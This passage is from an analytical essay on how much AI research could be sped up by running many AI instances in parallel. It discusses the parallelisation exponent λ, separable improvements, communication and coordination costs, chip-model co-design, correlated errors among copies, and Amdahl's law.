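4. A programmer writes a compiler that translates a neural network's calculations into operations the chip can perform.
5. An AI researcher trains a model that still works well despite the chip's errors.

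The steps draw on very different fields, but each needs information from the one before. Suppose each of the five steps would take one instance a year, and an owner has 500 instances and a λ of 0.5. The project takes 82 days if the steps have to happen in order, a speedup of 22, and would take 37 days if they could all happen at the same time, a speedup of 50. Neither estimate includes the time needed to make samples and chips.

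Teams can reduce the wait by agreeing on a provisional specification. The architect can assume a certain level of noise, design a chip for it and correct the design when the measurements arrive. Suppose instances can do 80% of each later step in advance this way and must do the other 20% in order. The project then takes about 44 days, a speedup of 42, which is most of the speedup that full independence would give. If the assumption is badly wrong, much of the early work is wasted. An owner with plenty of instances could have them prepare designs for several noise levels and discard those that don't match the measurements.

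AI software has similar dependencies. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* notes that most methods for making pretraining more efficient also change the finished model. Some make it slower or less capable in use, which can cancel the savings. Nous Research therefore looks only for methods that leave the finished model's architecture unchanged. With a rule like that, one team can work on training while another makes the model run faster, and neither has to wait. But both teams give up improvements that would require changing both training and how the model runs.

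### Whether improvements are separable

Two improvements are *separable* if each gives the same proportional gain with or without the other. The fall in the cost of training GPT-2 XL is an example. Chips that cut the cost of each calculation to a tenth and data that cuts the number of calculations to a third together cut the cost of training to a thirtieth. The improvements can come in either order, and the people who improve the data don't need to know anything about chips.

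Separable improvements may take work to combine. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, about a model-building contest, describes an entry that combined gains from at least two earlier entries. The entrant then added several new techniques to make a deeper model work. OpenAI praises the entrant for identifying which existing improvements mattered and combining them cleanly. The original contributors did not have to work together, but someone had to combine their improvements.

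Researchers can test whether improvements are separable by removing them from a finished model, first one at a time and then all together. Suppose two improvements do nothing on their own but double efficiency together. Removing either one halves efficiency, so each seems to double it. Multiplying these gains gives four, which is twice the true gain. Now suppose either improvement doubles efficiency on its own and adding the other has no effect. Removing just one makes no difference, so the product is one, which is half the true gain. A product that is too high suggests that the improvements depend on each other, and one that is too low suggests that they overlap.

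Gundlach and colleagues ran this kind of test on four improvements to the transformer, including better ways to represent word positions and to keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, but all four together gave only 1.33-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than in the original because the other parts do not suit it. In a larger comparison that also included the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. That adds little new evidence, since the same four improvements account for almost all of the difference.

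The strength of the effect depends on the method of measurement. The 1.33-fold figure comes from trends fitted to models of several sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7-fold for the same four improvements, which is much closer to the prediction. The improvements seem to depend on each other, but the experiments do not show how much.

Even partial dependence can make it harder to find improvements in parallel. The optimiser Adam makes transformers more efficient to train, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers. A team working on optimisers before transformers existed would have had less reason to choose Adam. Similarly, if 1,000 instances each test a change on today's model, some may reject changes that would be valuable when combined with others. They can also test combinations, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of changes. A set of 100 changes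 contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

### What the speedrun's history could show

Trammell suggests using the NanoGPT speedrun to study how well AI research can be divided. One of his proposals is to check whether the improvements in the contest's past records are separable, in which case different people could have discovered them at the same time. If later improvements work much better with earlier ones in place, people could probably have found them only in order.

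Some of the early records build on earlier ones, while others appear independent. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 7.8. The first is the starting point, and three of the nine improvements on it involve Muon, a new optimiser. One introduced Muon, a later one refined it, and another spread its extra calculations over several chips, so the last two depended on the first. The other six, which include a newer version of the PyTorch software library and the use of less precise numbers, don't obviously depend on Muon or on each other.

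If those descriptions are a good guide, the longest chain has three steps, so enough teams working at once could have made the nine improvements in three rounds. If each improvement took the same time, that would have been three times as fast as one team making them in turn. The six records that do not involve Muon account for 3.5-fold of the total 5.8-fold gain, so most of the progress did not depend on the chain.

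A proper test would require experiments. For each pair of records, a researcher could remove the earlier improvement, adjust the training settings and measure how much of the later gain remains. The 77 records form about 2,900 pairs. At 45 minutes per run, testing every pair once would take about three months on one machine with eight chips, or less on several. Rewriting the code would be harder, since later records often build on earlier code even when the ideas are unrelated.

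The test would rely on an incomplete history. The contest accepts a change only if it improves on the current best version, so the record leaves out ideas that worked well alone but not in combination. METR points out that failed attempts are also missing. And even if the test showed that an improvement could have worked without an earlier one, it would not show that anyone would have thought of it sooner, because the person who made it may have got the idea from the earlier one.

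METR found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a 6.7-fold gain, adapted ones for 3.0-fold and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the progress therefore came from work that other people had done for other purposes. For example, one contributor gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released part of PyTorch. The published software contained everything the contestants needed, so they didn't have to coordinate with its developers.

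This is probably the best evidence that people can make improvements to AI separately and combine them later with little communication. But the contestants began with a large stock of outside research. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an idea invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones. AI instances working beyond the human frontier would have no such stock of human results, so they would have to do the original research as well as combine it.

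## Returns to adding instances within one field

An owner with millions of instances would have to put thousands of them in each field, so the speedup depends largely on the parallelisation exponent, λ. Economists have tried to measure λ for human research, with little success. λ could also be higher or lower for copies of an AI than for people.

### Why extra researchers add less

The simplest reason is duplication. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random and tests it for a month. The number of different ideas they test grows more and more slowly:

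| Researchers | Different ideas tested | After doubling the researchers | λ for that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 18 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 63 | 87 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 87 | 98 | 0.18 |

In this example, λ falls as more instances join the field. An owner who assigns each instance a different idea avoids this loss, at least until the ideas run out.

Assignment does not help with the second reason: researchers take the best projects first. If the 100th-best project in a field is a tenth as valuable as the best, and the 10,000th-best is a hundredth as valuable, λ is about 0.5 even if nobody duplicates anything. Returns could also fall faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a version in which progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 1,000 researchers to a million would then only double the pace.

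Larger groups also spend more time on coordination, such as explaining results and agreeing on priorities. When a field grows quickly, it may also have to hire less able people. Copies of an AI are all equally able, so estimates of returns based on human headcounts may be too low for AI.

Some studies of science fit this picture. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* describes work by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that the list of most-cited papers changes more slowly as fields grow. Staša Milojević counted the distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles. The count grew from 1900 but began to fall after 2005, which suggests that more papers now deal with the same ideas. UChicago News' *Are we making AI too human* describes a model that Evans and colleagues built from about 90 million papers, in which breakthroughs became rarer even as research grew.

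Crowding could cause all of this, but so could ideas getting harder to find. The citation patterns may also arise because people in a large field can't read everything and keep citing the papers everyone knows. AI instances that can read every new paper may not have this problem.

### What historical data can show

The equation with λ comes from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. An earlier model by Paul Romer had in effect set λ to 1 and β to 0, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Jones's model allows for each extra researcher adding less than the last (a λ below 1) and for ideas getting harder to find (a β above 0), but these two effects are hard to tell apart.

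Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain why. If research effort and technology both grow at steady percentage rates, the benefit of extra researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That requires

λ × growth rate of research effort = β × growth rate of technology

so the data reveal only the ratio of λ to β. From 1948 to 2014, US research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Productivity, meaning how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41%. The ratio is therefore about 0.27, which is consistent with very different values of λ:

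| λ | β | Effect of suddenly having 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 1,000 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 32 times as fast |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 6 times as fast |

All three rows fit steady growth equally well. The choice between them made little practical difference while the workforce grew by 5% a year, but it matters a great deal if AI increases the workforce 1,000-fold.

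The US figures fluctuated a little, which in principle provides some information about λ. But effort and productivity moved so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data separate the two exponents only about as well as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference.

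The same problem affects the best-known study of falling research productivity, by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2020). They found that steady percentage gains in chips, crop yields and health took more and more research effort. Their main estimate for the US economy, a β of 3.1, assumes that λ is 1, meaning that the whole decline comes from ideas getting harder to find. If λ is lower, part of the decline comes from crowding. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes its λ of 0.75 from Bloom and co-authors, who assumed this value rather than measuring it. It pairs the lower λ with a lower β of 2.4, which leaves the ratio of λ to β almost unchanged.

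According to Clancy, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose from about 100 to 150 bushels per acre. Yields grew by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels a year, so the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%. Extra crowding can't explain this slowdown, since research effort hardly changed, but a β of about 1 fits. The lack of change in effort also means that we can't estimate λ from this case. To do that, we would need research effort to change sharply while the technology stays about the same.

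Bloom and co-authors' results are also hard to apply to AI instances because of how they measure research effort. They divide total research spending by researchers' wages, which gives the number of people the money could have hired, but much of the money pays for equipment and materials. Doubling their measure therefore means doubling the laboratories as well as the staff, whereas a developer that runs more instances may have no more computing power for experiments.

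The chess program Stockfish provides better data. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers, and the number of tests per day has gone up and down enough to separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues estimate a λ of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, so doubling the number of tests made progress about 31% faster. Work on Stockfish is also close to a single field. But the estimate is for adding tests, not researchers, and volunteers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress is partly the cause of the testing. An AI developer could avoid this second problem by randomly varying the number of instances and measuring the effect.

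### Values used for AI research

AI companies publish too little to settle the question for their own field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates that algorithms become from about 1.5 to 10 times more efficient each year. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and there are no public figures for the computing power used to run AI systems that do research. Even the ratio of λ to β is therefore uncertain, and forecasters mostly choose λ by judgement.

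Tom Davidson of Forethought used 0.7 in a 2023 model of AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems. Informal estimates tend to be lower, with medians around 0.4 or 0.55 and suggestions as low as 0.2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.4, the average of estimates for three areas of AI research.

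| λ | Used or suggested by | Pace of 1,000 researchers relative to one | Effect of 50 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Lowest informal suggestion | 4 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | Some informal estimates | 16 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* | 63 | 10 |
| 0.7 | Davidson's 2023 model | 126 | 15 |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 178 | 19 |
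| 1.4 | Chan and colleagues | 16,000 | 239 |

The highest and lowest values are hard to believe if they apply to groups of every size. The lowest, which imply that 1,000 researchers are worth so little, are more plausible for enlarging a group that is already big, as in the example of the 100 ideas. That case is also more relevant to AI, since leading companies already employ thousands of researchers.

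Some low values of λ may reflect more than crowding. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, for example, adding researchers without adding computing power has an exponent of only 0.3, half the model's λ. Someone with this case in mind could reasonably suggest 0.3 or 0.4 without disagreeing about crowding. Whitfill and Wu apply λ to thinking and computing power combined, so in their model extra experiments can be redundant too.

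A λ of 1.4 means that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. This can happen in a small field, where a few more people make it worthwhile to build shared tools. But a λ of 1.4 also implies that 1,000 researchers progress about 16,000 times as fast as one, which is unlikely. The estimates behind the figure are also very imprecise. Erdil and colleagues made a similar estimate for computer vision, with a median of 1.41 and a 90% range from 0.29 to 6.02. The range was this wide because they had only one overall rate of progress to work with.

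The value of λ affects forecasts even when the ratio of λ to β is fixed. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if nothing else holds it back, fully automated AI research would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. With the same ratio and starting pace, this would take about three years if λ were 0.6, and about four and a half years if λ were 0.4. Chan and colleagues warn that such models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

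### Three companies

Another approach is to ask how much slower AI research would be with fewer and slower researchers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* credits this thought experiment to Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland. It compares three imaginary companies over the same calendar year, with the same total computing power:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
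|---|---|---|---|
| Working time, as the researchers experience it | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Median at best | Mixed | All world-class |
| Nvidia H100 chips, at the researchers' pace | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. SlowCorp's staff think at one-fiftieth of normal speed, so a year feels like a week to them and their computers seem 50 times as fast. AutomatedCorp's staff are AI instances that think 50 times as fast as people.

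Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. The original comparison gives a gap of tenfold or more. If there is nothing special about the speed and number of today's researchers, the gap between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp should be at least as large, because AutomatedCorp adds relatively more workers. The best guess for that gap is about 20-fold.

The simple model with a λ of 0.6 gives similar results. Leaving out differences in ability, it makes NormalCorp about 11 times as fast as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 23 times as fast as NormalCorp. Most of the second gain comes from faster thinking. Thinking 50 times as fast makes research 7.1 times as fast, while having 50 times as many researchers makes it only 3.2 times as fast. AutomatedCorp would be about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp with a λ of 0.2, and about 31 times as fast with 0.75. An intuition that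 it would be around 20 times as fast is therefore weak evidence about λ, and gives little support to near-linear returns to more instances.

The two steps may also differ. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and could not finish an ordinary training run in a week. It would do badly in today's world partly because current methods suit companies like NormalCorp. If AI research had developed under SlowCorp's conditions, training runs might take a day, and software might already do much of the routine tuning. SlowCorp would probably still be slower, but it is hard to say by how much. The gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp may therefore overstate what AutomatedCorp would gain.

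A thousand research groups might also find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and the difficulty of managing them might grow faster than their number. These problems are a good reason to estimate a speedup of 10 rather than 20, but a weaker reason to expect no large speedup, because AutomatedCorp's researchers would still be faster and more able.

### Fields that people already work in

The earlier formula gives a larger speedup for more fields because it compares many instances with a single instance that works through the fields one at a time. NormalCorp's 4,000 people already work in parallel. If AI progress depends on 200 fields, NormalCorp has about 20 people in each, so it already gets most of the benefit of dividing the work by field. With 50 times as many researchers and enough computing power, each field progresses 50^λ times as fast, or about 10 times as fast if λ is 0.6. The result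 would be the same with 20 fields. Relative to today's pace, then, having many fields increases the speedup only if some of them have few or no human researchers.

Estimates of λ for a whole discipline may already include the benefit of opening new fields, because researchers open new subfields as the discipline grows. If eight times as many researchers work in twice as many subfields, a λ of 0.4 within each subfield looks like 0.6 for the discipline. Anyone who uses 0.6 within each field and then adds the benefit of new fields counts it twice.

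In Young's growth model, the extreme case of this spreading, new product lines absorb all the extra researchers, so neither the individual lines nor the economy improves faster than before. Within each line, more researchers would still speed up progress and ideas are not getting harder to find, though someone who looked only at the totals might conclude otherwise.

Such spreading probably does not fully explain falling research productivity, because Bloom and co-authors found the same decline in single technologies such as computer chips. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel object that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology, as when cars replaced horses. But Bloom and co-authors also studied health as a whole, which includes new kinds of treatment such as antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy, and still found that each year of life saved took more and more research.

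In Young's model, the new product lines are separate, and improving one does not improve the others. AI instances could likewise spread over drug design, legal software and thousands of other products. Their total output might then grow almost in proportion to their number without making AI itself improve any faster. The argument about many fields holds only if the fields are separate enough to avoid crowding and their results all improve the same AI.

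### Copies that make the same mistakes

People who work in the same field have different teachers, experience and tastes, so one may pursue an idea that the others dismiss. Copies of one AI have the same weights and may all dismiss it. If each researcher has a 5% chance of taking an unfashionable idea seriously, the chance that at least one of 100 people who judge independently does so is over 99%. If 100 copies always reach the same judgement, the chance stays at 5%. Ten different AI models that judge independently would raise it to 40%.

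Real copies would fall somewhere in between. They have different contexts, and developers usually add some randomness to their output. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, the average judgement of N copies is as reliable as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With a ρ of 0.1, 1,000 copies are worth just under ten independent judges, and no number of copies is worth more than ten.

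Shared errors matter most when experiments are expensive. If the budget covers tests of only five ideas out of 100, and every instance favours the same five, extra copies add little. Which ideas they favour hardly matters if testing all 100 is cheap. Dividing the instances among fields does not solve the problem, since the same error can delay several fields at once. An owner can tell some copies to pursue ideas they consider unpromising, or train several different models, but training another frontier model costs far more than running another copy.

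### More researchers or better ones

The exponent λ also determines how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. If λ is 0.5, a researcher who is ten times as productive as normal is worth 100 ordinary ones in the same field. If λ is 0.25, that researcher is worth 10,000. The harder a field's work is to divide, the more an owner gains from better or faster instances compared with extra copies.

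*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* suggests that improving instances often helps more than adding them. It estimates that training a more capable model with twice the effective compute is about as useful as running four times as many copies of the old one. The evidence for this factor of four is thin. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 3.2, and studies of human productivity suggest about 5.7.

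Chan and colleagues point out that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If an insight requires someone to hold many facts in mind at once and see how they fit together, a thousand researchers who each understand a part may never find it. The power law in the equation cannot represent this, because it implies that enough ordinary researchers can always match an exceptional one.

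## How much the instances need to communicate

According to premise 3, instances in different fields need little communication with each other. Trammell lists what a million AI researchers would have to do to be useful together: make plans that don't duplicate each other, learn from each other's results, spread out over promising directions and integrate their work. These tasks need very different amounts of communication, which can be divided into four kinds:

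| Kind of communication | Example | Do instances in independent fields need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | An instance learns which compound to study | Yes, but a very short message is enough |
| Reporting results | An instance reads that a compound failed | Within their own field, but rarely outside it |
| Agreeing interfaces | Chip and software teams settle which number formats a chip will support | Only if their results have to work together |
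| Joint thinking | Two instances exchange half-formed ideas about a proof | Only within their own field |

When fields are independent, instances working in different fields don't need to think together and can skip most reporting to each other. Independence doesn't reduce communication within a field, where thousands of instances may be working.

The speedup can be near-linear even if the instances spend some of their time communicating. If every instance spends a fifth of its time communicating, 1,000 instances get as much done as 800 that never communicate, and doubling their number still doubles their output. The speedup stops being near-linear only if the time each instance spends communicating grows with the number of instances.

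### Assigning work

As in the earlier example of a field with 100 ideas, 100 instances that choose at random among 100 directions cover only about 63 of them, but they cover all 100 if each is assigned a different one. If every instance has the same numbered list of directions, each assignment is a number from 1 to 100, which takes about 7 bits to send. Even with 100 million directions, it would take only 27 bits per instance. Writing the list is more work, but one instance can do it and the owner can copy it to all the others.

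In a long search, even choosing at random costs surprisingly little. Suppose one of 1,000 boxes contains a prize, and ten searchers open one box each at every step. If they divide up the boxes, they need about 50 steps on average. If each searcher opens boxes in its own random order, they need about 91. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, show that in such a search the uncoordinated group takes at most about twice as long, however many searchers there are. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, studied a harder version with an endless row of boxes. There, k searchers who never communicate can achieve a speedup of

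(k/4) × (1 + 1/k)²

which is about 250 for 1,000 searchers. In both versions the speedup keeps growing almost in proportion to the number of searchers, with no communication at all.

Research is rarely as simple as searching boxes for a prize, where a searcher recognises the prize at once and an empty box gives no information about the others. A failed experiment often changes which experiment is worth trying next. Fraigniaud and colleagues note that most problems cannot be divided efficiently without coordination.

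Since priorities change, someone also has to keep the assignments up to date. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four AI agents that shared notes and finished attempts while working on libexpat, a software library for reading XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of them built the same two features, and neither second version improved the best score. The first duplication began before either agent could see the other's attempt. The second time, one agent had announced its plan, but the other would have learned of it only by rereading the right note. The paper proposes an advisor that gives each agent an explicit assignment. Anthropic used a simpler method with nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 working on AI alignment research. It gave each copy a slightly different and deliberately vague starting direction so that they would not all pursue nearly the same idea.

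Assigning research directions to instances prevents duplicated work only if the directions differ. *Atria Dawn* (2026), an account of using AI to develop a new model, reports that AI agents' research proposals were too similar. If 100 proposals contain only ten different ideas, the 100 instances assigned to them will explore only ten ideas.

*Atria Dawn* recommends more communication between agents to make their proposals more varied, but too much can make them more alike. In *pAI/MSc* (2026), a system for machine-learning theory, agents working on theory and agents working on experiments sometimes shared too much context too early and adopted the same framing and each other's blind spots. Both can be right if agents should know early what the others are working on, but not what answers the others expect. The instructions for agent teams in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery*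 (2026) follow this principle. Agents start without knowing the favoured hypothesis, and a shared registry lists who is pursuing which approach. They exchange ideas only after recording their own findings, and a lead agent redirects those that converge.

### Brooks's law

The best-known warning about adding workers comes from software engineering. Brooks (1975) argues in *The Mythical Man-Month* that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without communicating, as when they reap wheat or pick cotton. Brooks's law, which he calls an outrageous oversimplification, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

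One of the book's examples shows why. Three people have four months for 12 person-months of work, but the first quarter takes them two months instead of one. That leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three then spends a month training them. After that month, five people have one month to do the remaining seven person-months of work, plus whatever the team lost by dividing the task again.

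Copies of an instance that already knows the project need no training, which removes one of the two kinds of extra work that Brooks describes. Five instances could do the nine person-months of work in 1.8 months and finish on time if dividing the task again took less than a week.

The other cost is communication among the workers. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n workers need n(n − 1)/2 channels, so doubling the workers roughly quadruples the channels. Dividing the workers into teams reduces the number:

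| Arrangement of 1,000 instances | Channels | Average per instance |
|---|---|---|
| All in contact with each other | 499,500 | 999 |
| Ten teams of 100, linked only through their leads | 49,545 | 99 |
| 100 teams of ten, linked only through their leads | 9,450 | 19 |
| 200 independent fields of five, with no links between fields | 2,000 | 4 |

The time a communication channel takes up depends on how much the instances use it. Suppose each instance writes a 500-token report every day and reads the reports of every instance it is in contact with, and that reading a million tokens would take it the whole day. If 1,000 instances all read each other's reports, each spends half its time reading, and together they do the work of 500. 1,500 instances would do the work of only 376, and 2,000 would have almost no time for anything but reading. If the original 1,000 were split into ten teams of 100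 and read only their own team's reports, they would do the work of about 950.

Independent fields reduce communication because instances don't have to read reports from other fields. But if the number of fields stays the same, each field will have more instances as the owner adds them. With 9,000 instances per field, as in the earlier example, no instance could read all the reports in its field, so the owner would have to divide each field into teams, and the team leads would have to decide what to pass on.

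### Modules and fixed interfaces

How much teams need to communicate also depends on how the work is divided between them. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide a small program. The program takes lines of text, makes new versions of each line by moving words from the beginning to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically.

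The obvious division has one module, or separately written part, for each step, with separate modules for reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing. All the modules use the same layout of the text in memory. Their programmers have to design this layout together before they can start, and a later change to it affects every module. In the alternative division, one module stores the text and the others call its functions to get, say, the third character of the second word. Only that module's programmers need to know how the text is stored, and they can change the layout without telling anyone. The teams have to agree only on the names of a few functions and the inputs they take, so they can start working separately much sooner.

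A good interface thus replaces many conversations with one agreement. Much of the AI industry already works this way. A researcher who trains a model with PyTorch does not need to talk to the people who designed the chip. Fields that affect each other can behave almost like independent ones as long as the interface stays the same.

Fixed interfaces can also reduce performance. Parnas warns that the better division will run much less efficiently if the program must switch modules for every small request. Programmers can avoid this with tools that merge the modules in the finished program. In AI, the equivalent is designing the chip and the model together, which makes the interface part of the research.

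### Designing chips and models together

A 2026 survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, describes progress as "increasingly a joint optimization" of the model, its number formats and the memory system. For example, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek adapted a model to Nvidia's H800 chips. The chips sit in groups of eight, called nodes, and data travels about four times as fast within a node as between nodes. The model contains 256 sub-networks called experts, and each token uses eight of them, plus one that every token uses. If those eight were on eight different nodes, each token would have to be sent over the slower network eight times. DeepSeek therefore designed the model to use experts on at most four nodes for each token, which at least halves this traffic.

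Information also has to flow the other way. Zhao and colleagues developed an 8-bit number format that gave more accurate training than the standard 8-bit formats. They did not use it, because converting numbers to and from the format on existing chips could have added 50% to 100% overhead. They suggest that chip makers build the conversion into future hardware, and the format has little value until people in that field do so.

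Joint design does not always require the two sides to communicate. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) fitted a model to an existing chip, Nvidia's Jetson Orin. The researchers evaluated 1,942 possible model designs on the chip, trained 170 of them and derived a formula that relates a model's design to its accuracy. The resulting model had 19% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than a standard model that ran at the same speed. This work required measurements of the chip, but no contact with its designers. Contact becomes necessary when both the chip and the model can still change, because a change to either may call for a change to the other.

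That kind of cooperation can still be fast. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) presented Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that it developed with the chip company Broadcom and based on its plans for future models and software. OpenAI says that getting from initial design to the start of manufacturing took nine months, and attributes the speed partly to close work between hardware and software engineers and partly to help from its own AI models. SemiAnalysis counts from the hiring of the team and says it took about 16 months. On several leading open-source models, Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that SemiAnalysis had been able to test, which SemiAnalysis credits to "extreme hardware software codesign".

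Premise 3 is therefore false for chips and models when developers want the best performance, but the amount of communication needed seems to have been manageable. Jalapeño is also meant to run all language models well, so its designers may have needed a general understanding of how such models use a chip more than constant updates on any particular model. A later section covers how long it takes to combine such parts into a working system.

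### Why human teams specialise

People divide research by field partly because learning a field takes years. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Benjamin Jones, 2008) argues that inventors have more to learn as knowledge accumulates, so they study for longer, specialise more narrowly and depend more on teams. The average number of inventors on a US patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999. The age at which inventors first patented rose by 0.66 years per decade, and inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields. Teams were larger in fields where each patent built on more earlier patents.

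The invention of the microprocessor shows a drawback of specialisation. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who by one account was probably the only person in the world who knew how to do that.

An AI model learns about many fields in training, and every copy has the same knowledge. A single instance might therefore do work that would take several human specialists explaining a great deal to each other. Jones also finds that a growing burden of knowledge slows economic growth in much the same way as ideas becoming harder to find. If longer education explains part of the fall in human research productivity, AI instances may avoid that part.

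Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial, since the specialists are usually the same general model with different prompts. An owner of AI instances can therefore divide work so that the least information has to pass between teams, even if each team then needs to know both physics and programming, whereas a company that employs physicists and programmers has to divide work partly by profession.

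### High bandwidth and its limits

Human organisations have many layers of management because one person can talk to only a few others. Genewein and colleagues expect that groups of AI systems could be much more centralised, especially if they are copies of one system with the same goals. An AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee. Directing a million workers takes six layers of management if each manager can supervise ten others, but only two if each can supervise 1,000. With fewer layers, messages can be delayed or distorted in fewer places.

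Copies can also share experience without writing reports. Training turns an instance's experience into small adjustments to the model's weights, called gradient updates. Genewein and colleagues note that instances of the same model can average these updates and share the result. Each copy then benefits from what the others learned. However, the shared training could make the copies more alike, and so more likely to make the same mistakes.

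For everything else, an instance still has to read each message it receives, which takes computing power and fills part of the context it could use for its own task. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that Anthropic's multi-agent research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, though much of the increase comes from doing more work rather than from communication. A later section covers measurements of coordination overhead. Epoch AI expects large gains only when the parts of a task need little shared context, but thinks that most economically important tasks can be divided this way. Dividing them also saves memory, because an instance that does five tasks in a row still has the first four in its context when it reaches the fifth, while five separate instances hold one each.

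Choosing which results to pass on is harder than sending them. Suppose the other fields produce a million results, of which 100 matter to chip designers, and a filter lets through 90% of the results that matter and 1% of the rest. The designers then receive about 10,000 results, but fewer than one in 100 is useful to them, and they miss ten of the important ones. Filtering better requires understanding both what a result means and what the chip designers are trying to do. This may be easier for an AI that knows both fields than for a human specialist, but faster communication alone does not solve the problem.

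### Insights that join two fields

The argument about many fields assumes that each insight lies within one field, but some of the most valuable insights may combine two. A materials scientist might reject a compound because its electrical resistance changes with use, while a chip architect is looking for that property to build a memory cell. If their teams never communicate, neither makes the discovery, and a project that needs it never finishes.

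An owner with many instances can search directly for insights that join two fields. There are 19,900 pairs among 200 fields, so 1.8 million instances are enough to put about 90 on every pair. Treating each pair as a small field of its own gives the instances about a hundred times as many fields to work in. This would be impractical with people, who would have to study two fields for years before they could start. If each field produces 100,000 tokens of results a day, an instance assigned to a pair would have to read 200,000 tokens a day. With one such instance per pair, the total would be about 4 billion tokens a day. Insights that join three fields are harder to cover, because there are about 1.3 million sets of three.

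An instance assigned to a pair may still miss the connection. The materials scientist may have recorded that the compound failed but not how its resistance changed. Even with all the facts, the instance has to recognise that a nuisance in one field is useful in another, and copies of the same model may all overlook this. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's copies are less varied than a human team, though he expects developers will eventually be able to make them more varied. Genewein and colleagues point out that a research institution can solve interdisciplinary problems that no single polymath could. They leave open whether a group of copies that differ only in their prompts and contexts would have the same advantage.

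## Steps that more instances cannot shorten

Instances that communicate perfectly still have to wait for serial steps. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the speedup when a share s of the work is serial and the rest divides perfectly among N instances:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the speedup approaches 1/s but never exceeds it.

| Serial share of the work | 100 instances | 1,000 instances | 1 million instances | Limit |
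|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With N instances, the speedup is close to N only if the serial share of the work is much smaller than 1/N. If the serial share equals 1/N, the speedup is about N/2. For a near-linear speedup with a million instances, the serial share must be far below one millionth, or far less than nine hours of a project that would take one instance 1,000 years.

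Integration is hard to avoid, because much of it can start only when the fields have results to combine. Suppose again that AI progress needs one insight in each of 200 fields, and that each insight takes one instance a year. Suppose also that combining them takes another year of work that instances can't divide. Integration is then only 0.5% of the work, but 200 instances need two years instead of one, so the speedup is about 100 instead of 200. With 1.8 million instances and a λ of 0.5, the research takes less than four days, but integration still takes a year and reduces the speedup from about 19,000 to 199.

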